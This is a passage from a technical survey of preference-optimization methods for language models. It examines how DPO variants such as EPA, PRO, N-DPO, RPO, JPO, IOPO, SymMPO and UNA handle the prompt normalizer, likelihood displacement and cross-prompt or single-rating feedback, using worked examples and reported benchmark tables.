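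In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note that DPO's guarantees require data that cover the whole policy class. Without such coverage, DPO can perform much worse than a policy whose responses the data cover thoroughly. They propose training several models on separate parts of the data and using the lowest rating that any of them gives each response.

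Since each model can have its own shift, the method first subtracts each model's average log-ratio over responses in the rest of the data. Suppose two models have learned probabilities of (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for A, B and C, and the average weights B and C equally. After the subtraction, both models give B −0.35 and C 0.35, but the first gives A −1.04 and the second gives it 0.91. Taking the lower value for A leads to the policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which is optimal only because one of the models was. The minimum limits how much probability can move to A, but it doesn't measure people's preference for A.

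### Adding responses to the comparison

Hong and colleagues instead change the preference model so that it covers every response. In their model, the probability that y is the best of all possible responses is

exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′))

Choosing the best of all the responses is the first stage of a Plackett–Luce ranking. This choice puts every response in a single group, so the best-fitting log-ratio reward is unique. In the example, people would choose A, B and C with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and only the policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) reproduces all three. The drawback is that the denominator of these probabilities is another sum over every response.

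Energy preference alignment (EPA) replaces that sum with one over a small sample:

−log{ exp(s_θ(x,y_w)) / Σ_y exp(s_θ(x,y)) }

The sum covers the preferred response, the rejected one, and a few from other prompts in the same training batch. The model scores them all as responses to x, so Z(x) still cancels. Without the responses from other prompts, the loss is ordinary DPO.

The idea came from an experiment in which DPO gave replies to a different question log-ratio rewards not much lower than those of the rejected responses, although people would almost never prefer such replies. Hong and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with several versions of the loss. AlpacaEval 2 gives the length-adjusted percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

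| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 8.2 | 6.44 |
| DPO | 17.4 | 7.55 |
| EPA, two borrowed responses | 19.2 | 7.71 |
| EPA, six borrowed responses | 16.6 | 7.57 |
| Two borrowed responses, no rejected response | 9.4 | 6.57 |
| DPO with a fixed margin | 22.3 | 7.67 |
| EPA with a fixed margin | 23.0 | 7.68 |

Borrowed responses help only when used alongside the rejected response, and using six gives worse results than using two. Requiring a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected responses improves DPO more than switching to EPA does. When both methods use that margin, EPA's lead over DPO shrinks to 0.7 points.

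The uniqueness theorem applies to the full sum, not to the sampled version. Adding the same number to every reward in the sample leaves the EPA loss unchanged, so responses outside the sample remain as unconstrained as before. Borrowing new responses for each batch widens the coverage, but most of them are irrelevant, not alternatives that a model is likely to write.

### Likelihood displacement

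In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred response while widening its margin over the rejected one. Pal and colleagues described the problem early in 2024 in *Smaug*, and Razin and colleagues named it likelihood displacement later that year in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on the effect and describes it as both probabilities tending to zero.

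A fall in the preferred response's probability can be correct. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11. People prefer B to A, yet B falls from 0.25 to 0.18 and A from 0.5 to 0.09, because C is better than both. The fall is harmful when the probability goes to worse responses, and a dataset that contains only the pair doesn't determine which case applies.

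Researchers have offered several explanations, and one concerns how the two updates interact. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x) with respect to the weights. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by roughly these amounts, multiplied by the step size and βσ(−u):

- preferred response: ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
- rejected response: g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²

A small gradient step on the DPO loss changes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses approximately in proportion to g_w · (g_w − g_l) and g_l · (g_w − g_l), where g_w and g_l are the gradients of those log-probabilities. The first product minus the second is ‖g_w − g_l‖², so the margin grows unless the gradients are equal. But both log-probabilities can fall. With g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the products are −1 and −3. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Yuan and colleagues with identifying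 this coupling, which they called gradient entanglement.

Another explanation is that the two responses are too similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) attributes this explanation to Pal and colleagues, who studied pairs that differ by only a few edits, and to Razin and colleagues, who studied similarity in the model's internal representations. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, which makes g_w·g_l large. But the preferred response's probability falls only if g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which also requires the rejected response to have the larger gradient.

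Ren and Sutherland's explanation, the squeezing effect, concerns the softmax function. A language model computes a number called a logit for each token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one. The gradient step that lowers its log-probability also raises the other two logits, each in proportion to its token's current probability. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 0.78, 0.22 and 0.002. Probability has shifted to the most likely token, not only from the third token but also from the second, which good responses may need.

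*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) argues that such accounts overlook the loss itself. A pretrained model gives responses in the data much higher probabilities than meaningless text, so forgetting during training tends to lower those probabilities. DPO has no term that would raise them again once the margin is wide.

The form of the loss can't be the whole cause, though. Suppose the policy has a separate logit for every response. A DPO step then raises C's logit by some amount δ and lowers B's by the same amount, so log π(C) changes by δ(1 − π(C) + π(B)), which is always positive. Training on B and C from the reference policy ends at about (0.49, 0.17, 0.34), with C more probable than before. C's probability can fall only if the responses share weights, as they do in a real network. The explanations are therefore compatible, because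 shared weights can push both probabilities down and the loss doesn't penalize the fall.

Most remedies act on either the preferred or the rejected response. Pal and colleagues' DPO-Positive adds a term to keep the preferred response from losing probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* makes the push against a rejected response depend on the pair's current probabilities. Other researchers remove the pairs that cause displacement, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping them. Its method, MixDPO, changes the order of training and outperformed DPO-Positive on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

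Another option is to add the negative log-likelihood of the preferred response to the DPO loss, but the example shows a risk. C is preferred in two thirds of the comparisons of B and C, so the added term is smallest at (0, 1/3, 2/3). That policy also minimizes the DPO loss. The combined loss therefore drives A's probability to zero, although nobody has compared A with anything, and the KL-penalized objective falls to 0.405.

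### Proximalized preference optimization

Guo and colleagues' method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), starts by splitting the DPO loss in two. If a fraction p of people prefers the first response of a pair and u is its margin over the second, the average loss is

−p log σ(u) − (1 − p) log σ(−u) = −(p − ½)u + KL(½ ‖ σ(u)) + ln 2

The equality follows from log σ(u) − log σ(−u) = u. The KL term compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability σ(u). It is zero when u = 0 and grows with |u|.

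Averaged over pairs, the −(p − ½)u terms become a sum over single responses. Each response's log-probability is weighted by its average chance of winning minus one half, so this term can be computed from ratings of single responses as well as from comparisons. The KL term is a regularizer that doesn't depend on the labels. If it covered every pair of possible responses, it would be zero only at π_θ = π_ref, which would leave no shift undetermined. DPO computes it only for the labeled pair, so adding the same amount to both responses' log-probabilities doesn't change it.

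Covering every response is impossible, so PRO combines all the unlabeled ones into a single "hyper response" H. The probability of H is one minus the total probability of the labeled responses, which takes almost no extra computation. Guo and colleagues prove that the labeled responses end up with the same probabilities as under the full regularizer, assuming an optimal solution exists. This requires a large enough coefficient α on the regularizer. At the optimum, every response that people favor on balance rises in probability relative to H, and every response they disfavor falls.

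For pairs, one version of the method, PRO-P, is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons, all recorded as ties, between each labeled response and H. A parameter η sets the share of sampling weight on the labeled responses. In the example, H is A. With η = 0.5, PRO-P has a unique solution of about (0.50, 0.21, 0.29), so C gains probability. But C beats B with probability 0.58 instead of 0.67, because the ties pull both responses toward the reference policy.

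These ties are assumed. People actually prefer both B and C to A, so the solution is far from the optimal policy. In a real model, H also contains almost all the probability, because even a 200-token response with an average token probability of one half has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. The log-ratio of H is therefore close to zero whatever happens to the labeled responses, and the regularizer in effect keeps each labeled response's log-ratio reward near zero. It doesn't control how probability moves among the responses inside H. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that most of those responses start with such low probabilities that they remain unlikely.

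Guo and colleagues first trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on conversations from the Anthropic-HH dataset. With DPO, responses became much longer and, according to a judge model, won less often against the preferred responses in the data, while length and win rate both stayed stable with PRO. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. They used paired responses for DPO and PRO-P, and responses individually labelled as desired or undesired for PRO-B and KTO, an earlier method for unpaired feedback.

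| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | IFEval | ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 | 61.8 |
| PRO-P | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 | 55.4 |
| PRO-B | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 | 59.8 |

PRO's lead over DPO is largest on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, but DPO is slightly ahead on ARC, a set of science questions. The table gives each method's best result over several values of β, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

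In a harder test, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses in Anthropic-HH, leaving about one for every hundred undesired ones. At first PRO-B won 5.6% of comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models produced repeated, meaningless tokens. Raising β by factors of ten and a hundred didn't help. Raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 brought PRO-B to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it reached with all the data. A strong regularizer can therefore prevent collapse when nearly every label is negative. The comparison with KTO is less informative because KTO has no such coefficient to tune. When 99% of the undesired responses were missing instead, the two methods began almost level, at 48.9% for PRO-B and 48.3% for KTO.

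### N-DPO and the pair's total probability

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty on changes in the total probability of the two responses. Its first form is

λ { log[ (π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) / (π_ref(y_w|x) + π_ref(y_l|x)) ] }²

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when the total is the same as at the start, so the pair can exchange probability but can't lose it to other responses. In the example, the reference total for B and C is 0.5. The only policy that keeps this total and makes C twice as probable as B is (1/2, 1/6, 1/3).

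The next table compares the ways of choosing a policy from comparisons of B and C alone.

| Method | Policy (A, B, C) | C beats B | KL-penalized objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO with a separate logit for each response | 0.49, 0.17, 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.565 |
| DPO plus negative log-likelihood | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.405 |
| PRO-P with η = 0.5 | 0.50, 0.21, 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.545 |
| DPO plus the penalty on the pair's total | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.549 |
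| Optimal policy | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.693 |

None of the methods finds the optimal policy, because the data contain no information about A. Each replaces the missing comparison with a default. Leaving A near its reference probability is a cautious default.

Whole-response probabilities are extremely small and depend heavily on length, so N-DPO replaces them in both the DPO loss and the penalty with π(y|x)^(1/|y|), the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The sum of two such means isn't the probability of any event. For a 100-token response, a fall in the mean from 0.50 to 0.45 divides the response's probability by about 38,000. The final penalty therefore restrains changes in average token probabilities but doesn't keep the pair's total probability constant.

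Im and colleagues attribute displacement to a lack of normalization in the implicit reward, because Z(x) cancels and nothing in the loss preserves a good estimate of it. They illustrate this with three responses whose likelihoods start at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. DPO lowers the first two and leaves the third unchanged, so the third makes up a larger share of the smaller total.

As the paper acknowledges, this can't happen in a language model with a softmax output, because its probabilities always sum to one. If the first two probabilities fall to 0.2 and 0.25, the third must be 0.55. The normalizer of the log-ratio reward is likewise always one. The penalty can change where the probability lies, but it doesn't estimate the normalizer of the reward behind people's choices.

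The token-level measurements are useful whichever diagnosis is correct. Im and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback and compared each token's log-probability before and after training. With DPO, most changes were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10. A fall of that size in one token alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. This helps explain how a model can write better text while its probability of the preferred responses falls. N-DPO made the extreme falls smaller and left the overall distribution nearly unchanged.

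The same pattern doesn't hold for the other models. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the average change per token went from −0.30 with DPO to −0.48 with N-DPO, and the largest fall grew from 23 to 40. On OLMo-7B, the largest fall shrank from 57 to 28, but the average change went from −0.16 to −0.38.

Im and colleagues attribute the effect on extreme tokens to a gradient inversely proportional to a token's probability, so that very unlikely tokens dominate the update. They are right that less likely tokens get a larger gradient, but they overstate the difference. The derivative of log π with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − π, which is at most one. A token with probability 10⁻⁷ therefore gets about twice the gradient of a token with probability one half, whereas inverse proportionality would give it five million times as much.

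The results for the Llama model are below. The last column is the average change from the starting model, in percentage points, over seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Seven tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 18.8 | 25.1 | 0 |
| DPO | 21.7 | 24.2 | −3.25 |
| N-DPO | 25.0 | 27.6 | +3.04 |
| DPO plus negative log-likelihood | 4.1 | 4.1 | +0.53 |
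| DPO-Positive | 15.9 | 20.7 | +1.38 |

N-DPO improves on DPO in every column. Its relative gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is 15%, although the abstract reports more than 20%. Much of this gain may come from length normalization. In a separate test, adding the penalty to length-normalized DPO raised its score only from 28.5 to 29.4. Both scores are higher than N-DPO's 25.0 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Adding the same penalty to SimPO, which is already length-normalized, lowered the Llama model's score from 26.7 to 25.5.

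## Why responses to different prompts cannot be compared

Every comparison so far has involved two responses to the same prompt, so both rewards contained the same β log Z(x). Responses to different prompts have different partition functions, so the difference between their β log Z terms stays in the loss.

### The term that remains

Let y₁ answer prompt x₁ and y₂ answer prompt x₂. Subtracting one inverted formula from the other gives

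r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂) = β log[π*(y₁|x₁)/π_ref(y₁|x₁)] − β log[π*(y₂|x₂)/π_ref(y₂|x₂)] + β[log Z(x₁) − log Z(x₂)]

The last term is zero only if the two prompts happen to have equal normalizers.

Suppose the running example with β = 1 is the first prompt, and a second prompt has the same reference probabilities but every reward is higher by ln 4. As shown earlier, this shift raises Z from 2 to 8 but leaves the log-ratio rewards unchanged. For any pair with one response from each prompt, the log Z terms therefore don't cancel, and they leave ln 2 − ln 8 = −ln 4 in the reward difference.

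| First prompt's response | Second prompt's response | True chance that the first wins | Chance from the log-ratios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | A | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| B | A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| C | C | 1/5 | 1/2 |

C on the first prompt and A on the second both have a reward of ln 4, so people should choose each equally often, but the log-ratios imply a four-to-one preference for C. In the second row, ranking the responses by log-ratio even puts them in the wrong order.

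Such comparisons can also damage a good policy. Suppose the policy is already optimal on both prompts and a developer adds the first row's comparison to the DPO data. The average push on the margin is 1/2 − 4/5 = −0.3. Training would therefore make C, the best response to the first prompt, less likely and A, the worst response to the second, more likely.

Each prompt has its own shift, so when a loss includes several prompts, the weights on the rewards must sum to zero for each prompt separately for the shifts to cancel. Comparing a response to one prompt with a response to another gives the first prompt a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so neither prompt's weights sum to zero, even though the total does.

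### Reading log-ratio rewards across prompts

A developer can use a DPO model's log-ratio to rank several answers to one question, but not to determine which of two questions the model answered better. In the example, the second prompt's rewards are higher, but both prompts have the same reference policy and the same optimal policy, so no calculation from the two models could reveal the difference.

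For the same reason, a single log-ratio threshold can't set the same standard of quality for every prompt. A log-ratio of zero corresponds to a reward of β log Z(x), which is ln 2 on the first prompt and ln 8 on the second. A filter that keeps only responses with positive log-ratios would keep C on both prompts. It would discard A and B on the second prompt, even though A is as good as the response C it kept on the first prompt, and B is better.

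Margins between two answers to the same prompt don't have this problem, so a developer can still compare the gap between C and A across the two prompts. In this example, the gap is ln 4 for both.

### Separate reward models have the same gap

The scores of a separate reward model usually can't be compared across prompts either, even though they contain no normalizer. Developers usually train the model on pairs of completions of the same prompt, as Lambert describes, so its scores are also free to shift by a different amount for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call this a well-known under-specification and note that guarantees for a fitted reward model usually need an extra constraint to resolve it.

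The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score cannot be read as a probability. Developers who want to use scores to block unsafe answers or route hard questions to a larger model first need to calibrate them into probabilities.

The limit therefore comes partly from the data, but in DPO better data can't remove it. A reward model also trained on cross-prompt comparisons could learn that the second prompt's rewards are higher by ln 4. A log-ratio reward can't represent that difference, because its own normalizer must equal one on every prompt.

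The lost information doesn't affect the optimal policy, because a reward shift that depends only on the prompt leaves that policy unchanged. If comparing responses across prompts improves a policy, it must do so indirectly, for example by teaching the network which features make answers good for many prompts.

### The precedent in statistics

Statisticians face the same trade-off in conditional logistic regression, which medical researchers use when they match each patient with a healthy person of similar background. Suppose that member i of group g has an illness with log-odds α_g + b v_i, where v_i is an exposure such as smoking, b is its effect, and α_g is the group's own intercept. If exactly one of two members is ill, the probability that it is the first is

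exp(α_g + b v₁) / [exp(α_g + b v₁) + exp(α_g + b v₂)] = σ(b(v₁ − v₂))

The intercept cancels, as β log Z(x) does in DPO, so researchers don't have to estimate one for every group. Estimating these intercepts works badly when groups are small. With groups of two, ordinary logistic regression with a separate intercept for each group gives an estimate of b that converges to twice the true value.

A drawback of comparing only within groups is that anything a whole group shares cancels too. A study that matches people exactly by age can't estimate the effect of age, and a pair in which both people are ill, or neither is, contributes no information. Similarly, comparing responses to the same prompt can't show that one prompt received two good responses and another received two bad ones.

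*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) traces the link with preference models to a 1973 paper by Springall, which made the Bradley–Terry score a weighted sum of measured features. Fitting that model is logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. α_g is a free parameter, whereas Z(x) in DPO follows from the rewards and the reference policy.

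### Dropping the normalizers for similar prompts

*Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares every preferred response in a training batch with every rejected one, including those for other prompts. The method, RPO, writes each reward with its β log Z(x) term, then drops that term from both rewards in each comparison. It multiplies each difference in log-ratio rewards by a weight proportional to exp(−d/τ), where d measures how far apart the two prompts are in meaning and τ sets how fast the weight falls as d grows. The weights for each preferred response sum to one.

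Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar normalizers and that dissimilar prompts get too little weight to matter. They also acknowledge that the algorithm assumes Z(x) is the same for all prompts.

Even similar prompts can have very different values of β log Z, so the term does not generally cancel when their responses are compared. For example, the reference model may answer "Multiply 12 by 13" correctly 90% of the time but "Multiply 48,271 by 90,637" only 0.1% of the time. If a correct answer has a reward of 1, any other answer has a reward of 0, and β = 0.1, then β log Z is about 0.99 for the first prompt and 0.31 for the second.

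The weights also fall off slowly. The main experiments used τ = 0.5 and eight prompts per processor. If those prompts are unrelated, with d = 1 between any two, the same-prompt comparison gets a weight of 0.51. The seven others, which are treated as negligible in the argument, share the remaining 0.49.

In the tests, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the Anthropic-HH dialogue data. The results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model were:

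| Method | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| DPO | 72.3 |
| RPO, all comparisons weighted equally | 68.4 |
| RPO, weight of 0.8 on the same prompt | 69.9 |
| RPO, similarity weights, unpaired data | 75.0 |
| RPO, similarity weights, paired data | 78.5 |

Ignoring the normalizers for all prompts alike did worse than DPO, and giving more weight to similar prompts did better, which fits the argument. But each win rate was measured on only 256 prompts and has a standard error of nearly three points. On summarization, DPO and either similarity-weighted version differed by less than two points, which is smaller than that error.

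The weights also lower the effective β, because they multiply the margin inside the logistic function. DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the lowest value in the comparison, so some of RPO's gain could come from the lower β. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, also presents the RPO loss without the normalizers.

### Scoring the prompt together with the response

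Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, asked annotators which of two responses better answered its own instruction. Their method, joint preference optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of the response with that of the whole text, prompt included. Its reward is

β log[p_θ(x,y)/p_ref(x,y)] = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log[p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the prompt's own tokens. Bansal and colleagues describe the prompt term as a correction factor. It can do exactly the work of the missing normalizer.

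To see why, apply the KL-penalized objective to prompts and responses together. The optimal distribution is then p*(x,y) = p_ref(x,y) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z_all, with a single normalizer for all prompts. Summing over the responses gives p*(x) = p_ref(x) Z(x)/Z_all, and therefore

β log[p*(x)/p_ref(x)] = β log Z(x) − β log Z_all

The last term is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in any comparison.

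Suppose the reference model in the example gives each of the two prompts a probability of 1/2. Then Z_all = 5, and the optimal probabilities of the prompts are 1/5 and 4/5. C on the first prompt has a joint log-ratio of ln 2 + ln 0.4, and A on the second has −ln 2 + ln 1.6. Both equal ln 0.8, so the predicted preference is 1/2, which is correct. The drawback is that training also changes the probability the model assigns to each prompt, which has no direct use when users write the prompts.

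People found it slightly harder to compare responses to different prompts. Two annotators agreed on 62% of these comparisons for summaries and 68.8% for dialogue, against 69% and 70.1% when the responses shared a prompt. When both responses had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost them, annotators still chose a winner 71% of the time. Same-prompt data leave out this information about how responses compare across prompts.

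When annotators compared an earlier winner with an earlier loser, they did not prefer the winner in 48% of cases. Bansal and colleagues take this as evidence that preferences depend on the context of the comparison. But fixed rewards could produce the same pattern if some prompts have better answers overall. In the example, C wins on one prompt and A loses on the other, though the two are equally good.

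GPT-3.5 supplied the training labels and also judged the results against the datasets' own responses. The table gives the win rates of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, averaged over three training runs and three sampling temperatures.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO | 72.9 | 75.0 |

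JPO had about twice as many comparisons as DPO here, because it used both same-prompt and cross-prompt comparisons. With the same total as DPO, split evenly between the two kinds, it still reached 71.9% on summaries. Cross-prompt comparisons alone gave 71.7%. That dataset contained only one summary of each post, so no chain of comparisons linked two summaries of the same post, and the model must have learned about good summaries in general.

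The method has limits when the prompts are of different kinds. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an annotator who compares an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbor's wifi may simply favor the harmless request.

### Putting all prompts on one scale

Sun and colleagues train a separate reward model on cross-prompt comparisons, so they don't need to assume anything about a normalizer, but they do assume that people judge answers to all prompts on a common scale. Their theory recovers the true reward up to an additive constant, which is the same for all prompts only if the data link the prompts to one another.

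They also prove that random cross-prompt pairs are easier to label correctly on average, if the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. For example, if the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the better of two random responses to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If the prompts' average rewards also vary with a standard deviation of 1, this rises to 72.5% for random cross-prompt pairs. But half the variance in the cross-prompt reward differences comes from differences between prompts, which do not affect the optimal policy.

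The experiments suggest the labels help anyway. Sun and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons for each of six language models and two datasets, then used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt. Cross-prompt training generally gave better picks, even though this test requires only same-prompt rankings. The gain was large when the two responses in each same-prompt pair were similar in quality, and mostly disappeared when each pair contained the best and worst of ten responses.

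An existing reward model labeled the pairs in all these runs. Developers normally train such models on same-prompt pairs, so the model's scale across prompts may itself be arbitrary. The model also applied that scale consistently, whereas the people in Bansal and colleagues' study agreed less often across prompts. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, studies which pairs are most worth labeling and finds that allowing cross-prompt pairs significantly improves labeling efficiency.

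### Cancelling both normalizers

A loss can use two prompts and still cancel both normalizers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, take two instructions that differ in a few constraints, each with its own correct response. The method compares the two matched combinations with the two mismatched ones:

[r(x₁,y₁) + r(x₂,y₂)] − [r(x₁,y₂) + r(x₂,y₁)]

The terms β log Z(x₁) and β log Z(x₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This leaves the sum of two ordinary DPO margins inside a single logistic function.

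On IFEval's strict measure, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 59.9% with IOPO and 52.7% with DPO, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 78.2% with IOPO and 71.5% with DPO. Another test scored one response under two prompts instead of using the four-way comparison, so the normalizers did not cancel. This version scored lower than one that used only same-prompt pairs on 11 of 16 measures, but never by more than 1.6 points. The drop may have been small because the paired instructions were so similar.

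The same problem arises in models that read images, because the image is part of the prompt. Several methods, including mDPO, train a model to give a correct description a higher log-ratio with the original image than with an altered one. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that the two images have different normalizers, which these methods drop without justification. Their alternative, SymMPO, finds a similar image with its own correct response and compares the two responses under each image separately, so the normalizer cancels from each margin. It also penalizes any difference between the two margins.

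They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model with all three methods on the same 21,400 image–prompt pairs:

| Test (%) | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HallusionBench, accuracy | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| AMBER, accuracy | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 |
| MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 |
| Object-HalBench, hallucination rate | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

SymMPO beats mDPO on all four, but mDPO beats DPO on two of them despite its leftover normalizers. Cancellation is not the only change in SymMPO, which also penalizes unequal margins. Without that penalty, its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose to 54.2%, worse than mDPO's. SymMPO's full loss is also not free of the normalizer, because one of its terms compares the log-ratio of a single response with a fixed threshold.

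## Why single ratings do not cancel the normalizer

Many chat services let users rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are much easier to collect than comparisons, but each one concerns a single response, and the dataset may contain no other response to the same prompt. The loss then has only one reward, so there is no second β log Z(x) to cancel the first.

### Two models of a single rating

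The simplest model of a numerical rating is that the score R equals the reward r(x,y). A developer can then fit the policy by least squares. Substituting the inverted formula, with π_θ in place of π*, gives the loss

[ R − s_θ(x,y) − β log Z(x) ]²

For good/bad labels, the simplest model is that a user marks a response as good with probability

p(good | x, y) = σ(r(x,y)) = σ( s_θ(x,y) + β log Z(x) )

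The normalizer stays in both expressions. It cancels only if the derivatives of the loss with respect to a prompt's rewards add to zero. With a single rating there is only one derivative, and for a response marked good it is −σ(−r), which is never zero.

In the running example with β = 1, users mark A, B and C as good with probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. The log-ratios alone would give 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3.

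Ratings also contain information that comparisons lack. If all three rewards rose by 5, people would still prefer C to B two thirds of the time, but they would mark even A as good 99.3% of the time. Absolute ratings therefore fit only one member of the reward equivalence class, here (0, ln 2, ln 4), while comparisons fit every member equally well. The member that fits the ratings is usually not the log-ratio reward.

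### What happens without the term

If we drop β log Z(x) and fit the log-ratio reward to the score itself, no policy can fit the scores in the example exactly, because its probabilities would have to sum to 2. The fitted policy depends on the overall level of the scores. The table shows the policy that minimizes the average of (R − s_θ)² when all three responses appear equally often in the data.

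| Scores | Normalizer | Fitted policy (A, B, C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r − 5 | 0.013 | 0.003, 0.003, 0.993 |
| r − ln 2 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |
| r | 2 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| r + 5 | 297 | 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 |

The optimal policy is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) in every row, but the shortcut gives this policy only when the normalizer is one. When the scores are too high, the fitted policy moves toward the mix of responses in the data, which here is one third each. When the scores are too low, the fitted policy puts nearly all its probability on one response.

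In a real model, the rated responses usually have so little total probability that the policy can match all their scores exactly. Dropping β log Z(x) still causes an error, because on every prompt a response then gains probability if its score is above zero, rather than above β log Z(x). Suppose β = 0.1 and the scores of the rated responses to a prompt range from 1 to 2. A perfect fit makes even the lowest-rated response e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as it was before training.

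Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the centred loss in GVPO. Squared error on single rewards requires Z(x), and omitting that term leads to a suboptimal policy. DRO and QRPO instead keep the term. DRO learns it, while QRPO makes it possible to calculate.

### UNA

The shortcut is the basis of unified alignment (UNA), a framework for comparisons, labels and scores (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024). For scores, UNA minimizes the squared difference between the score and the log-ratio reward. For labels, it sets the target to 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

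The derivation starts from the KL-penalized objective, whose best policy has the form π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/λ. It then sets λ to 1, which removes the prompt term, but λ must equal Z(x) for the policy's probabilities to sum to one. In the example, Z(x) is 2. An appendix to the paper derives an equivalent equation.

Wang and colleagues describe their reward as the special case of DPO's reward with Z(x) = 1. This is true of the log-ratio reward, whose normalizer is always one. The scores come from human raters or a reward model, so their normalizer need not be one. UNA also rescales the scores to a common range, but a single rescaling can't correct a term that varies from prompt to prompt.

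The main experiments used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated two responses to each prompt. The table gives the average score over seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 45.9 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 56.0 |
| KTO | 47.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 56.4 |
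| UNA, labels | 48.0 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 55.3 |
| UNA, scores | 50.4 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 61.4 |

When trained on labels, UNA clearly outperforms both DPO and KTO only on Mistral, although the paper reports a general advantage. The version trained on scores does much better, but it had more detailed feedback and a learning rate six times as high as the other methods. These results show that the shortcut can work in practice, but they don't show that it finds the optimal policy.

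Dropping β log Z(x) does less harm in UNA's online version, where the current policy writes the responses and a reward model scores them. The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the average of (s_θ − R)∇log π_θ over the policy's own responses. A β log Z(x) term inside the parentheses would drop out of this average, as it does in RLHF, so the expected update points in the same direction as the gradient of the RLHF objective. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, online UNA and RLHF differed by at most 0.64 points on each of the seven tests.

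### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

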